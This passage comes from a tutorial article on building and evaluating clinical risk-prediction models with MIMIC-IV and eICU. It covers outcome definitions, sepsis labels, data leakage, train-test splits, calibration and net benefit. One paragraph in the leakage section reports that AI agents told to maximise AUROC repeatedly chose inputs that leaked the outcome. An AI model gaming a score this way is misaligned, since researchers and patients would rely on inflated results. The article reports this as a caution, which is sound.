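Small assumptions about missing data can also create false cases. One sign of stage 1 kidney injury is urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour for at least 6 hours. Rockenschaub and colleagues assume a weight of 75 kg when a patient's weight is missing. A woman who weighs 50 kg and produces 30 ml an hour has a normal rate of 0.6, but the assumed weight would lower her calculated rate to 0.4, and she may be labelled as having kidney injury.

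### When the outcome is a staff decision

Admission to a ward or an ICU depends on how ill the patient is, but also on whether a bed is free, what the hospital's policy is and whether staff think intensive care would help. If the ICU is full and the woman stays on a ward, her ICU admission label is "no". Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff (2024), in *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms*, warn that a hospital's processes directly affect ICU admission labels, which makes the labels hard to transfer to other hospitals.

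ICU admission can be a poor measure of severity. In *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) studied 361,927 adult ED visits in Rome, excluding trauma and patients who died or entered the ICU within the first hour. Of the 1,452 patients who died within 24 hours, only 94 had been admitted to the ICU. The patients who died had a median age of 81, compared with 68 for the ICU patients. Some had probably declined intensive care, or staff had judged that it would not save them. A model that predicted ICU admission perfectly would rate almost all of the patients who died as low risk.

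Triage nurses put 63% of future ICU patients in the most urgent category, but only 53% of those who died. NEWS had the opposite pattern, with a median of 6 points for patients who died and 5 for those who entered the ICU. We would expect this if nurses and ICU doctors share a view of who benefits from intensive care, so a comparison between nurses and a model depends partly on which outcome the researchers choose. Combining death with ICU admission helps because the label then includes both groups. But ICU admissions made up 68% of the combined outcome in Rome, so a model trained on it would still mainly predict whom staff send to the ICU.

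Researchers also use the word "deterioration" for quite different events:

- *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, which describes a warning score for ward patients, counts death on the ward or a transfer from the ward to the ICU within 24 hours.
- *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* counts death or cardiac arrest at any time in the stay, and finds the cardiac arrests from diagnosis codes.
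- *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* counts a transfer only if the child dies or needs a breathing tube, new breathing support or drugs for the circulation within 12 hours. It also counts deaths on the ward.

The definition in the children's study comes closest to measuring illness, since a precautionary transfer to the ICU does not count on its own. However, the study excludes children who went to the ICU but needed none of these treatments. A hospital using the model could not exclude them, and they are probably the hardest cases to classify.

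### Which deaths count, and how soon

Death is a less ambiguous outcome than ICU transfer, but researchers still have to decide where and when a death must occur to count. In the eICU benchmark, 6,167 patients died in hospital, 4,575 of them in the ICU. If the outcome were ICU death, the other 1,592, about a quarter, would be labelled as survivors.

Hospital mortality is similarly incomplete because it excludes deaths after discharge. A patient sent to a hospice to die therefore counts as a survivor. Researchers can find many of these deaths in MIMIC-IV but not in eICU. If one hospital sends dying patients to a hospice and another keeps them on a ward, the first will record lower mortality for equally ill patients, and a model trained on its data will underestimate their risk of death.

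The work of Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues clearly shows the effect of the prediction horizon. They predicted death from information collected in the first 90 minutes of a visit to the Boston ED, and included only patients who had an electrocardiogram in that time, which gave 129,057 samples.

| Death within | Samples with the outcome | Prevalence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 816 | 0.6% | 0.960 |
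| 7 days | 2,273 | 1.8% | 0.943 |
| 28 days | 5,150 | 4.0% | 0.912 |
| 365 days | 17,756 | 13.8% | 0.877 |

The inputs and the model are the same in every row. Patients who will die within a day often have very abnormal measurements already, so they are easier to rank. Staff are also most likely to have noticed these patients' condition, and have less time to change what happens to them. The higher AUROC at 24 hours therefore doesn't make that prediction more useful than the one at 28 days. The 24-hour AUROC is also less certain, since the test set was a twentieth of the data and would have contained only about 40 of these early deaths.

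### Sepsis has several definitions

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common target for prediction and one of the hardest to label, because no single test confirms it. The current research definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, which measures how badly six organ systems are working. In hospital records, "suspected infection" usually means that staff took a culture and gave antibiotics at around the same time. This definition therefore excludes patients whose infection nobody suspects, even though an early warning would help them most.

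Sepsis-3 labels can depend more on whether staff suspect an infection than on the organ score. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) reports that a model with suspected infection as its only input explained 98% of the variation in the labels. In that data, a patient with a suspected or confirmed infection had a 98% probability of a positive label, so the organ score added very little. A model trained on such labels largely predicts when doctors will order cultures and antibiotics.

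The rule needs further changes in eICU, where few hospitals have culture results. Rockenschaub and colleagues accepted antibiotics alone as evidence of suspected infection if treatment continued for at least three days or until death. Even so, 80 of the 208 hospitals had no sepsis cases, almost certainly because of gaps in their records, and the researchers excluded them. The remaining eICU stays had a sepsis rate of 4.7%, close to the 5.6% in MIMIC-IV, but the two figures are based on different evidence of infection.

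Sepsis-3 also doesn't define exactly when sepsis begins. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) compared three readings of onset on MIMIC-III: the rise in the organ score, the first suspicion of infection, or whichever came first. If the woman's organ score rises at hour 6 and staff take a culture at hour 10, a flag at hour 8 is two hours late by the first reading and two hours early by the second.

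Cohen and colleagues found between 867 and 2,178 ICU admissions with sepsis, depending on the definition of onset and the time window. They trained three kinds of model on each version of the data. The best model had an AUROC of 0.829 when onset was the earlier of the two events, and the worst had 0.844 when onset was the suspicion of infection. Someone who compared those two figures from separate papers would choose the wrong model. Much of the difference came from the patient group, because the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering the ICU, and an earlier onset time excludes more people. When they applied the strictest exclusions to every version, the AUROC of one model that used suspicion of infection as the onset fell from 0.856 to 0.805.

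Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on the same patients under different definitions of sepsis. They ran a widely used commercial model from Epic, an electronic health record supplier, on 198,494 hospital encounters in one US health system without showing staff the scores.

| Definition | Main purpose | Prevalence | AUROC |
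|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The hospitals had trained the model on the Sepsis-3 definition, but it ranked patients best under SEP-1. A supplier could report the model's performance as 0.94 and a critic could report it as 0.85, from the same scores for the same patients, by using different definitions of sepsis.

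Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the model predicted sepsis before staff recognised it. When they kept only the predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75, but it did not fall when they used the order for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found a smaller effect at four other sites, where the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when researchers scored the model against the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. The median warning time before that sign ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The model seems to find some cases early, but how many depends on which staff action counts as recognition.

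### Diagnoses taken from billing codes

A simpler way to label sepsis is to use its diagnosis code. The code has no time of onset, so it can't support an hourly warning, and it is often missing. In *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025) compared billing codes with doctors' reviews of 10,334 patient charts from ten German hospitals. Only 30.7% of the patients with severe sepsis had the right code. Coding rules and payments differ in the United States, so the figure may not apply to Boston. However, *Sepsis in silico*, a review of electronic definitions of sepsis, also concludes that labels based on billing codes miss many cases.

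Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, 31 of them have a diagnosis code for it, and a model correctly flags 80 of the 100. If the codes define the outcome, at most 31 of those flags will count as correct and at least 49 will count as false alarms. A researcher who trusts the codes will conclude that the model is much worse than it is.

The error can also make a model look better than it is. In the German data, the coded patients had an average of 4.0 failing organs at the start, compared with 2.6 for the uncoded patients, so the codes capture the more obvious cases. This may be why *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, which pooled results from many studies, found better discrimination with code-based labels than with Sepsis-3. The paper treats the two as different prediction tasks. Researchers still use codes on the Boston data, as in *Explainable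 Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, whose audit lists the code-based labels among its limitations.

Expert review is more accurate but slow. *Sepsis in silico* describes a Dutch project in which an 18-member committee labelled 375 ED visits, with two experts judging each case independently. For *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, a specialist team confirmed cases within hours, while the patients were still in hospital. That team saw only patients flagged by an alert, a test result, a screening check or a colleague, so even these labels can miss cases that nobody suspected.

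### Outcomes after treatment

Every label in these databases records what happened to a patient who received care. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same measurements, and 40 of them would die without treatment. Staff recognise the danger and treat all 100 immediately, and 10 die. A model trained on their records will predict a 10% risk for such patients. That estimate is accurate as long as they get the same treatment. If a nurse concludes from it that the next such patient can wait, that patient's risk could be closer to 40%.

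Adding treatments to a model's inputs often improves its score. Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, found that this substantially improved predictions for sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV. One likely reason is that treatments reflect how ill the doctors thought a patient was. Doctors give noradrenaline to the sickest patients, so the drug is associated with death even when it keeps people alive. This association can differ at a hospital that gives the drug earlier or to less ill patients.

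Treatment is also part of some labels. A patient with high lactate counts as being in circulatory failure once staff give her a drug to raise her blood pressure, even if it never falls below 65. Starting dialysis is enough for a label of stage 3 kidney injury. Two hospitals with identical patients can therefore record different numbers of failures if one treats sooner.

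## Preparing and splitting the records without leaking the answer

After choosing an outcome and a moment of prediction, researchers turn the raw tables into one table with a row for each prediction, then split the rows into training and test sets. Mistakes at either stage can cause leakage, where a model uses information it would not have at the moment of prediction, or the training and test sets share information. Leakage usually raises the test score, but the gain disappears when a hospital uses the model on new patients.

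### From raw records to model inputs

Johnson and colleagues did not clean MIMIC-IV, because they wanted it to reflect real clinical records. If a nurse typed 1,040 for a pulse of 104, the database still has 1,040. Researchers catch such errors by setting limits for each measurement. The code for the public ED benchmark, *mimic4ed benchmark* by Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2022), uses limits from an earlier project. It deletes impossible values, such as an oxygen saturation above 100%, and replaces possible but implausible ones with the nearest plausible value.

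Range limits don't catch a plausible number in the wrong unit. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) prepared MIMIC-IV and eICU data for a model that uses the first 48 hours of ICU records to predict death in hospital. Some eICU hospitals reported C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, in milligrams per decilitre and others in milligrams per litre, a tenfold difference. Nurses recorded temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and some oxygen settings were fractions while others were percentages. The researchers had to convert or select values to make the two databases comparable.

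Categories must also be converted to numbers. Means of arrival can become yes-or-no columns, one each for ambulance, helicopter and walking in. Diagnosis codes take more work. The tutorial *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* points out that several codes can identify one disease, so grouping them takes clinical knowledge.

Finally, researchers choose a time window and summarise what happened in it. For their simpler comparison models, Uddin and colleagues used each measurement's last value, mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and count over the 48 hours. They kept only one eICU reading an hour so that the counts would be comparable. Monitor readings in eICU come every five minutes and vital signs in MIMIC-IV about every hour, so the same care would otherwise have produced about 12 times as many readings in eICU.

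### When a missing test carries information

Most models need a number in every cell, so researchers often fill blanks with the median of the recorded values. But blanks in hospital records are rarely random. A doctor orders a lactate test because a patient looks ill, so having a result at all is a warning sign, whatever its value. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) cites a study in which, for many laboratory tests, the timing of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did. Many researchers therefore add a missingness indicator, a column that records whether staff took the measurement.

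Leaving out patients with missing tests creates a different problem, because a score is then tested mainly on patients whom staff already considered ill enough to investigate. *COMBIO* (2026) built a risk score from routine blood tests, and its main comparison on MIMIC-IV required albumin and several other results. The death rate was 6.5% among the 28,988 test admissions that had all the required results, compared with 2.4% among all admissions.

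Missingness indicators that improve a model at one hospital may not help at another. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 7,762 ICU patients from the Boston hospital, first with summaries of their measurements and then with added information on when and how often staff took them. The added information raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 on later patients at the same hospital. On eICU patients, the AUROC went from 0.819 to 0.818, which shows no clear benefit.

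The two databases differ greatly in what they record. Uddin and colleagues counted how many ICU stays of at least 48 hours had each measurement in that time.

| Measurement | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 99% | 65% |
| Clotting test (INR) | 92% | 50% |
| Lactate | 68% | 36% |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | 24% | 5% |

A model trained on the Boston data may learn that a missing lactate result means clinicians weren't worried about the patient. In eICU, the result may be missing only because the hospital tested less often or because it wasn't recorded in the database, so the model could underestimate that patient's risk.

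Observation patterns can still be useful outside the hospital that produced them. When Pike trained on many eICU hospitals, the patterns improved predictions both at eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston, even with a training set as small as the original one. He suggests that varied measurement habits in the training data matter more than the number of patients, although he could not separate the effect of that variety from other differences between the databases.

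The signal can also change within one hospital. If an ED starts testing lactate in every patient with a fever, the order no longer shows that anyone was worried. Pike simulated data loss by randomly deleting three-quarters of the measurements from eICU test records. The model that used observation patterns then did worse than the one without them, but retraining on equally sparse records restored its advantage. Hospitals that use such a model therefore need to monitor testing habits as well as patients. The gain may not justify this extra work. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* predicted bloodstream infections and found that three ways of handling missing values performed similarly with and without missingness indicators.

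### Inputs from after the prediction

Diagnosis codes, which coders assign after discharge, are the best-documented source of leakage in MIMIC. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. The AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976 on patients who were not in the training data. The strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, so such a model mostly identifies deaths that have already happened or that staff already expect.

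Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. Of the 92 that predicted an event in the current admission, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that same admission as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this. A flag that marks a condition as present on admission doesn't solve the problem, because coders add it after they assign the code. Codes from earlier admissions are safer if nobody has edited them since.

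An experiment with codes alone shows how much they reveal, but not how much they would add to a model without other leaks. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured what other leaking inputs add. They first predicted death in hospital from information available 24 hours after admission, using 430,731 MIMIC-IV admissions, then added procedures, length of stay and laboratory results from later in the stay. The AUROC rose by only 0.07, so a reader who looks only at that measure could easily miss the leak. The AUPRC, the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, rose by 0.38. Only 2% of these patients died, and the leak removed many of the false alarms that the model would raise without it.

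Length of stay can enter a model by accident. Uddin and colleagues found that an earlier version of their own model used the total time in the ICU, which nobody knows at 48 hours. When they removed it, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834. They also changed the scaling of some inputs, so the size of the effect is approximate.

A model meant for triage has even less information to work with. In the Boston ED data, these inputs would all leak:

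- The table of dispensed medicines shows what doctors ordered after they examined the patient. If the woman's antibiotics left the cabinet 90 minutes after she arrived, a triage model can't know about them.
- The departure time gives the length of the ED visit. That is a fair input for predicting a return visit at the moment of departure, but not for a prediction at triage.
- Insurance and language are in MIMIC-IV's table of hospital admissions. If a researcher links that table to ED visits through the admission number, patients who were sent home will have blanks, and a model that predicts hospitalisation can read the answer from them.

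Matching records by patient number alone can link an X-ray to the wrong hospital admission. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examined a released dataset that pairs MIMIC chest X-rays with hospital records. Its creators had labeled all of each patient's X-rays using just one of that patient's admissions. Only 36% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission, and 32% had labels from a later one. The vital signs and other inputs probably came from the wrong admission too.

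Restricting inputs to a fixed early window prevents many of these errors. It also excludes orders for comfort care and the withdrawal of treatment near the end of a stay, which *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) identifies as a source of inflated mortality scores. The window must be based on when information reached the record. If a nurse takes the woman's blood at 14:00 and the result arrives at 14:50, a prediction made at 14:30 can't use it. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using storage time over other timestamps, and ask authors to state when each kind of input becomes available.

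These checks are becoming more important as researchers use AI agents to build models. Bao and colleagues asked agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to maximise the AUROC on an artificial hospital dataset. Both chose inputs that leaked the outcome in all ten runs, but in none of ten when instructed to predict at admission. A Claude Fable 5.1 agent avoided these inputs under both instructions. A simple program that adds whichever input improves the score most also chose them, so the cause is the goal of a high score, not something specific to language models.

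### Test records that influence training

Even inputs with the right timing can leak information if researchers prepare the training and test records together. If they fill missing values with the median of all the records, or scale each measurement by its overall mean and standard deviation, the test patients influence the training data. The effect is usually small, because the test patients hardly change a median taken over several hundred thousand visits. The ED benchmark avoids it by taking the medians from the training set and using them for both sets. Applying fixed limits on impossible values before the split is harmless, since the limits don't depend on the other patients.

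The effect can be much larger when a preparation step uses the labels. For example, a researcher might replace each complaint with the share of patients with that complaint who went to the ICU. If only one patient in the database had a particular complaint, and that patient is in the test set and went to the ICU, the input becomes 100% and gives away the answer.

Resampling before the split is a common mistake of this kind. SMOTE, a popular method for rare outcomes, creates artificial patients by mixing the measurements of two similar real patients. Suppose a test patient with the outcome has a pulse of 112 and breathes 26 times a minute, and a similar training patient has values of 116 and 28. SMOTE could add an artificial patient to the training set with values of 114 and 27, labelled as having the outcome. The model would then be trained on a close copy of a patient used to test it.

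In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 300 applications of SMOTE from many fields and estimated that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it. They also describe an investigation that found more than 20 preterm birth studies with near-perfect scores, which fell sharply when the data were split before resampling. Of 71 studies of methods for imbalanced data, 36 did not report whether they resampled only the training set, so readers cannot check them for this error.

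Researchers can also leak the test set by using it to make modeling choices. If they try 50 versions of a model and report the one with the best test score, part of its lead over the others is luck. Intharah and colleagues found that in 35 of the 71 studies, researchers used results on the evaluation data to choose settings for their own method or the amount of resampling. Researchers usually avoid this by comparing versions on a third group of records, the validation set, and using the test set only once, at the end.

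### Four ways to split the records

Even without these mistakes, a test score depends on which records researchers keep apart.

| Split by | What stays together | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | Nothing; each visit is assigned at random | How well does the model predict other visits from the same period, many by patients it has already seen? |
| Patient | All stays by one patient | How well does it predict for new patients at the same hospital in the same years? |
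| Time | All stays in one period | Would it have worked in the years after its training data? |
| Hospital | All stays at one hospital | Does it work at a hospital that contributed no training data? |

The public ED benchmark splits the data by visit, using a random fifth of the 441,437 adult visits as its test set. The test set has 88,287 visits by 65,169 patients, or 1.4 visits each, whereas patients in the full data average about two. Random assignment must therefore have put many repeat patients in both the training and test sets.

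The adult visits come from at most 216,877 patients, so at least 224,560 visits (51%) were by people who came more than once. If a patient has two visits and one is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. If the patient has three visits, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set rises to 96%. At least 41% of test visits should therefore involve a patient from the training set, and the real share is probably well over half.

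When one patient's visits are in both the training and test sets, the effect on the scores depends on the outcome. A woman with severe heart failure may come to the ED five times and be admitted each time. If her first four visits are in the training set, a flexible model can learn her unusual combination of age, illnesses and past visits and use it to predict the fifth admission, which would raise the score for hospitalisation. For death, the same pattern could make the model underestimate her risk at her last visit, because her earlier visits are all labelled "survived".

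The benchmark's AUROC of 0.819 for hospitalisation is therefore probably somewhat too high as an estimate for new patients. The inflation may be small, since much of these models' accuracy comes from vital signs, age and triage level. Researchers could measure it by splitting the records by patient number, which is in the same files, and retraining the models.

Hospitals see many returning patients, so a test that includes them can be realistic. But a random split of visits also trains the model on some patients' later visits and tests it on their earlier ones. A split by time can keep returning patients in the test set while placing all training visits before the test visits.

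Even after a split by patient, test records from the same patient are not independent. *Representation Before Training* (2026) kept each MIMIC-IV patient on one side of the split, yet 75% of the test hospitalisations came from patients with two or more hospitalisations in the test set. Ten admissions from one patient provide less evidence than ten from different patients. Researchers should therefore treat the patient, not the admission, as the unit when they calculate a margin of error.

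Of the two databases, only eICU can be split by hospital. Pike divided the eICU hospitals into groups, trained on all but one group and tested on the group left out, then repeated this until every group had been left out once. A random split by patient would have put patients from most hospitals in both the training and test sets, and the model could have learned each hospital's habits in ordering tests from the training data.

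### How to test on later years

Because MIMIC's maintainers shift each patient's dates separately, sorting visits by date puts them in nearly random order. Two fields make an approximate chronological test possible. The anchor_year field gives a shifted year for each patient, and anchor_year_group gives the real three-year period that year corresponds to.

Suppose the woman with the cough has an anchor year of 2158 and an anchor year group of 2011–2013, and visited the ED in 2158 and 2163. Her first visit took place between 2011 and 2013, and her second was five years later, between 2016 and 2018. If the test set starts in 2017, the second visit could belong in either the training set or the test set. A cautious researcher would train only on visits that must have happened by 2016, test only on visits that can't have happened before 2017, and leave out the rest. Pike applied a similar rule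 when he kept only MIMIC-IV stays whose earliest possible year was 2013 or later.

MIMIC-IV's field names can be misleading. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) describes anchor_year as the real year of admission and uses it to order MIMIC-IV admissions, but Johnson and colleagues document that this year is shifted. If the code follows the paper's description, what the paper calls a strict temporal split mixes early and late patients almost at random.

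Uddin and colleagues used the year groups correctly. They trained their model on patients from 2008 to 2016, and its AUROC was 0.878 on other patients from those years, 0.900 on the 2017–2019 group and 0.896 on the 2020–2022 group. For this outcome at this hospital, the model ranked later patients at least as well as earlier ones, even in a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers can test a triage model on MIMIC-IV-ED in a similar way by holding back 2017–2019. They can do little testing of this kind with eICU because it gives times relative to ICU admission and covers only two discharge years.

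Some ready-made tools can't split records by time. *SurvBench* supports only random splits by patient, although its documentation recommends a split by time for researchers who mainly want to know how a model will do in later years.

### Checklist for reading a published study

1. Does the paper state the moment of prediction, and would staff have every input by then?
2. Do any inputs come from diagnosis codes, procedures or length of stay in the same admission?
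3. How did the researchers handle missing values, and does the model use the fact that a test is missing?
4. Did they split the data before they filled in values, scaled, selected inputs or resampled?
5. Can the same patient appear in both training and test data?
6. Did they choose the final model without looking at the test results?
7. If the paper reports a test on later MIMIC patients, did the researchers use anchor_year_group?
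8. Does the split match the claim? A random split within one hospital can't support a claim about other hospitals or future years.

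## Measuring performance when the outcome is rare

Even with clean inputs and a fair split, a test score can be misleading when the outcome is rare. In the public ED benchmark, 5.93% of adult visits had the critical outcome (death in hospital, or entry to the ICU within 12 hours). A program that never flagged anyone would classify 94.07% of visits correctly (its accuracy) but miss every patient who had the critical outcome.

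A model with an AUROC of 0.88, the best result on the benchmark for this outcome, should have a sensitivity and specificity of roughly 80% each.

| | Critical outcome | No critical outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 474 | 1,881 | 2,355 |
| Not flagged | 119 | 7,526 | 7,645 |
| Total | 593 | 9,407 | 10,000 |

The model's accuracy is 80%, fourteen points lower than the useless program's, because accuracy counts a needless check and a missed death as equally bad. Many researchers still rely on accuracy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, while papers at the third, a health conference, mostly used AUROC.

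### How prevalence changes the number of false alarms

The model's positive predictive value is 474 out of 2,355, or 20%, so staff get about four false alarms for each patient the model finds. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

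The table applies it to 10,000 visits at two hospitals where the model has the same sensitivity and specificity.

| Prevalence | Patients with the outcome | Found | False alarms | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.93% | 593 | 474 | 1,881 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 1.85% | 185 | 148 | 1,963 | 7% | 13.3 |

Staff at the second hospital answer almost as many alarms as staff at the first, but find fewer than a third as many patients with the outcome. The model would need a specificity of 94% to bring precision back to 20%. Prevalence this low is normal for models that make repeated predictions. In *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (2017), which uses MIMIC-III, the patient died within 24 hours in only 2.06% of 3.4 million predictions.

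Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that staff can accept a positive predictive value below 50% if the outcome is often fatal and the check is brief. They suggest reporting the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one with the outcome. This number is 5 at the first hospital and 14 at the second.

Readers can also use the formula to check published results. For death in hospital, predicted from the first 24 hours of eICU data, Sheikhalishahi and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 53% and a positive predictive value of 66%. These figures are consistent only if half of the patients died, but the death rate in the full group was 8.4%. The researchers oversampled the rarer class to balance their data, which may explain the discrepancy. At a death rate of 8.4%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 15%.

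### Checking the size of the risk estimates

Sensitivity and specificity depend on which patients are above the threshold, but they don't show whether a patient with an estimated risk of 20% really has a 20% risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes increasingly strict checks of calibration. The simplest divides the number of patients who had the outcome by the number the model predicted. In the paper's example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than predicted.

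The next two checks fit a small logistic regression to the test data:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the risk estimate

The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the estimates are too high on average, as often happens after resampling. An intercept of −0.69 means the odds should be halved, so an estimate of 20% should be 11%. The calibration slope is the value of b when a and b are both fitted. It should be 1, and a lower value means the estimates are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, the true risk is 75% for patients with an estimate of 90% and 25% for those with an estimate of 10%. The ovarian model had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its estimates had about the right spread but were too low.

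Both numbers can look good while a model overestimates some risks and underestimates others. A calibration plot shows these errors. Researchers sort patients by estimated risk, divide them into perhaps ten equal groups and plot the observed share with the outcome against the average estimate, or they fit a smooth curve to the individual patients' data. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If 1,000 patients have an average estimate of 40% and 300 of them have the outcome, their point falls below the line.

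With a rare outcome, most of the groups are near zero and contain few events, so the plot needs confidence intervals and a close look at the region around the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues advise against replacing the plot with a statistical test. Such a test can miss serious errors in a small study and, with tens of thousands of visits, can find a statistically significant error that is too small to matter.

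Good calibration is also not enough, because a model that gave every ED patient a risk of 5.93% would match the overall rate exactly without helping staff decide whom to see first.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the risk estimate and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. For a patient with an estimated risk of 20%, the squared difference is 0.64 if she has the outcome and 0.04 if she doesn't. Lower is better, but a score can be low simply because the outcome is rare. Giving every patient the average risk produces a Brier score of 0.056 at a prevalence of 5.93% and 0.018 at 1.85%.

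Researchers therefore need to compare a model's Brier score with that of the constant estimate. Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, tested five early warning scores on 50,645 patients in Rome, of whom 2.4% died or entered the ICU within 24 hours. The Rapid Emergency Medicine Score (REMS) had the best Brier score, 0.0220, where 0 is perfect. This was less than 8% lower than the constant estimate's score of 0.0238.

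### Net benefit and decision curves

None of these measures shows whether using a model leads to better decisions than doing without it. Net benefit does, by subtracting the cost of false alarms from the benefit of finding patients:

Net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, N the number of visits and t the threshold. The last factor weights false positives by how many needless checks staff would accept to find one patient. At a threshold of 10%, they would accept up to nine, so each false positive subtracts a ninth of the benefit of finding one patient.

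If the model in the example reaches its 80% sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, its net benefit is 0.0474 − 0.1881/9, or about 0.027. That is equivalent to finding about 265 patients in 10,000 visits with no false alarms. Flagging everyone finds all 593 patients but raises 9,407 false alarms, for a net benefit of about −0.045. Flagging no one always gives 0, so the model is better than either alternative.

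The same calculation at the hospital with a prevalence of 1.85% gives −0.007, which is worse than using no model. The model overestimates risk at this hospital, which its AUROC would not show. Every patient it flags has an estimated risk of at least 10%, but only 7% of them have the outcome. If the model were well calibrated, at least 10% of them would, and the result couldn't be negative.

Hospitals differ in how many false alarms they can tolerate, so researchers plot net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, in what is called a decision curve. These are three points from a possible curve for the first hospital (the counts at 5% and 20% are invented).

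| Threshold | False alarms accepted per patient found | Patients found | False alarms | Net benefit of model | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 540 | 2,881 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 9 | 474 | 1,881 | 0.027 | −0.045 |
| 20% | 4 | 300 | 650 | 0.014 | −0.176 |

Net benefit is best compared across each row. The model's net benefit falls from top to bottom partly because false alarms count for more at higher thresholds, so the column doesn't show that 5% is the best threshold.

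The Brier score is closely related to this curve. Flores and colleagues show that it equals the average loss from decisions at every threshold from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. They agree with critics that no clinician would use most of those thresholds, so they propose a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. This version suits a hospital that can name a range but not a single threshold.

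### F1 and macro F1

Many machine learning papers report the F1 score instead, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

FN is the number of false negatives. For the model in the example, F1 is 948 / 2,948, or 0.32. Treating "not flagged" as the prediction of interest gives an F1 of 0.88 for the patients without the outcome. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, giving each class equal weight however rare it is. Here it is 0.60, but a model that never flagged anyone would still score 0.48. Macro F1 is more common in tasks with several classes, such as the five triage levels.

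Weighting the average by class size would give 0.85 for the same model. A reader who sees only "F1" can't tell whether the model scored 0.32, 0.60 or 0.85. This is one reason Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, want authors to state how they averaged.

Using F1 also sets how much each type of error counts, without input from staff. In the table of thresholds, F1 rises from 0.27 at 5% to 0.32 at 10% and 0.39 at 20%. A researcher who maximised F1 would choose the 20% threshold and find 240 fewer patients than at 5%. For a hospital willing to accept 19 false alarms per patient found, that choice would reduce the net benefit from 0.039 to 0.027.

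Van Calster and colleagues also object that F1 is improper at most of the thresholds doctors would use, meaning that estimates other than the true probabilities can score better on average. When they corrected the ovarian model's estimates, the Brier score improved but F1 and accuracy got markedly worse.

### The dispute over AUPRC

The AUPRC is the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, so it does not require choosing a threshold. Researchers usually estimate it with average precision. They rank patients from highest to lowest estimated risk, calculate the positive predictive value at each patient who had the outcome, and average those values.

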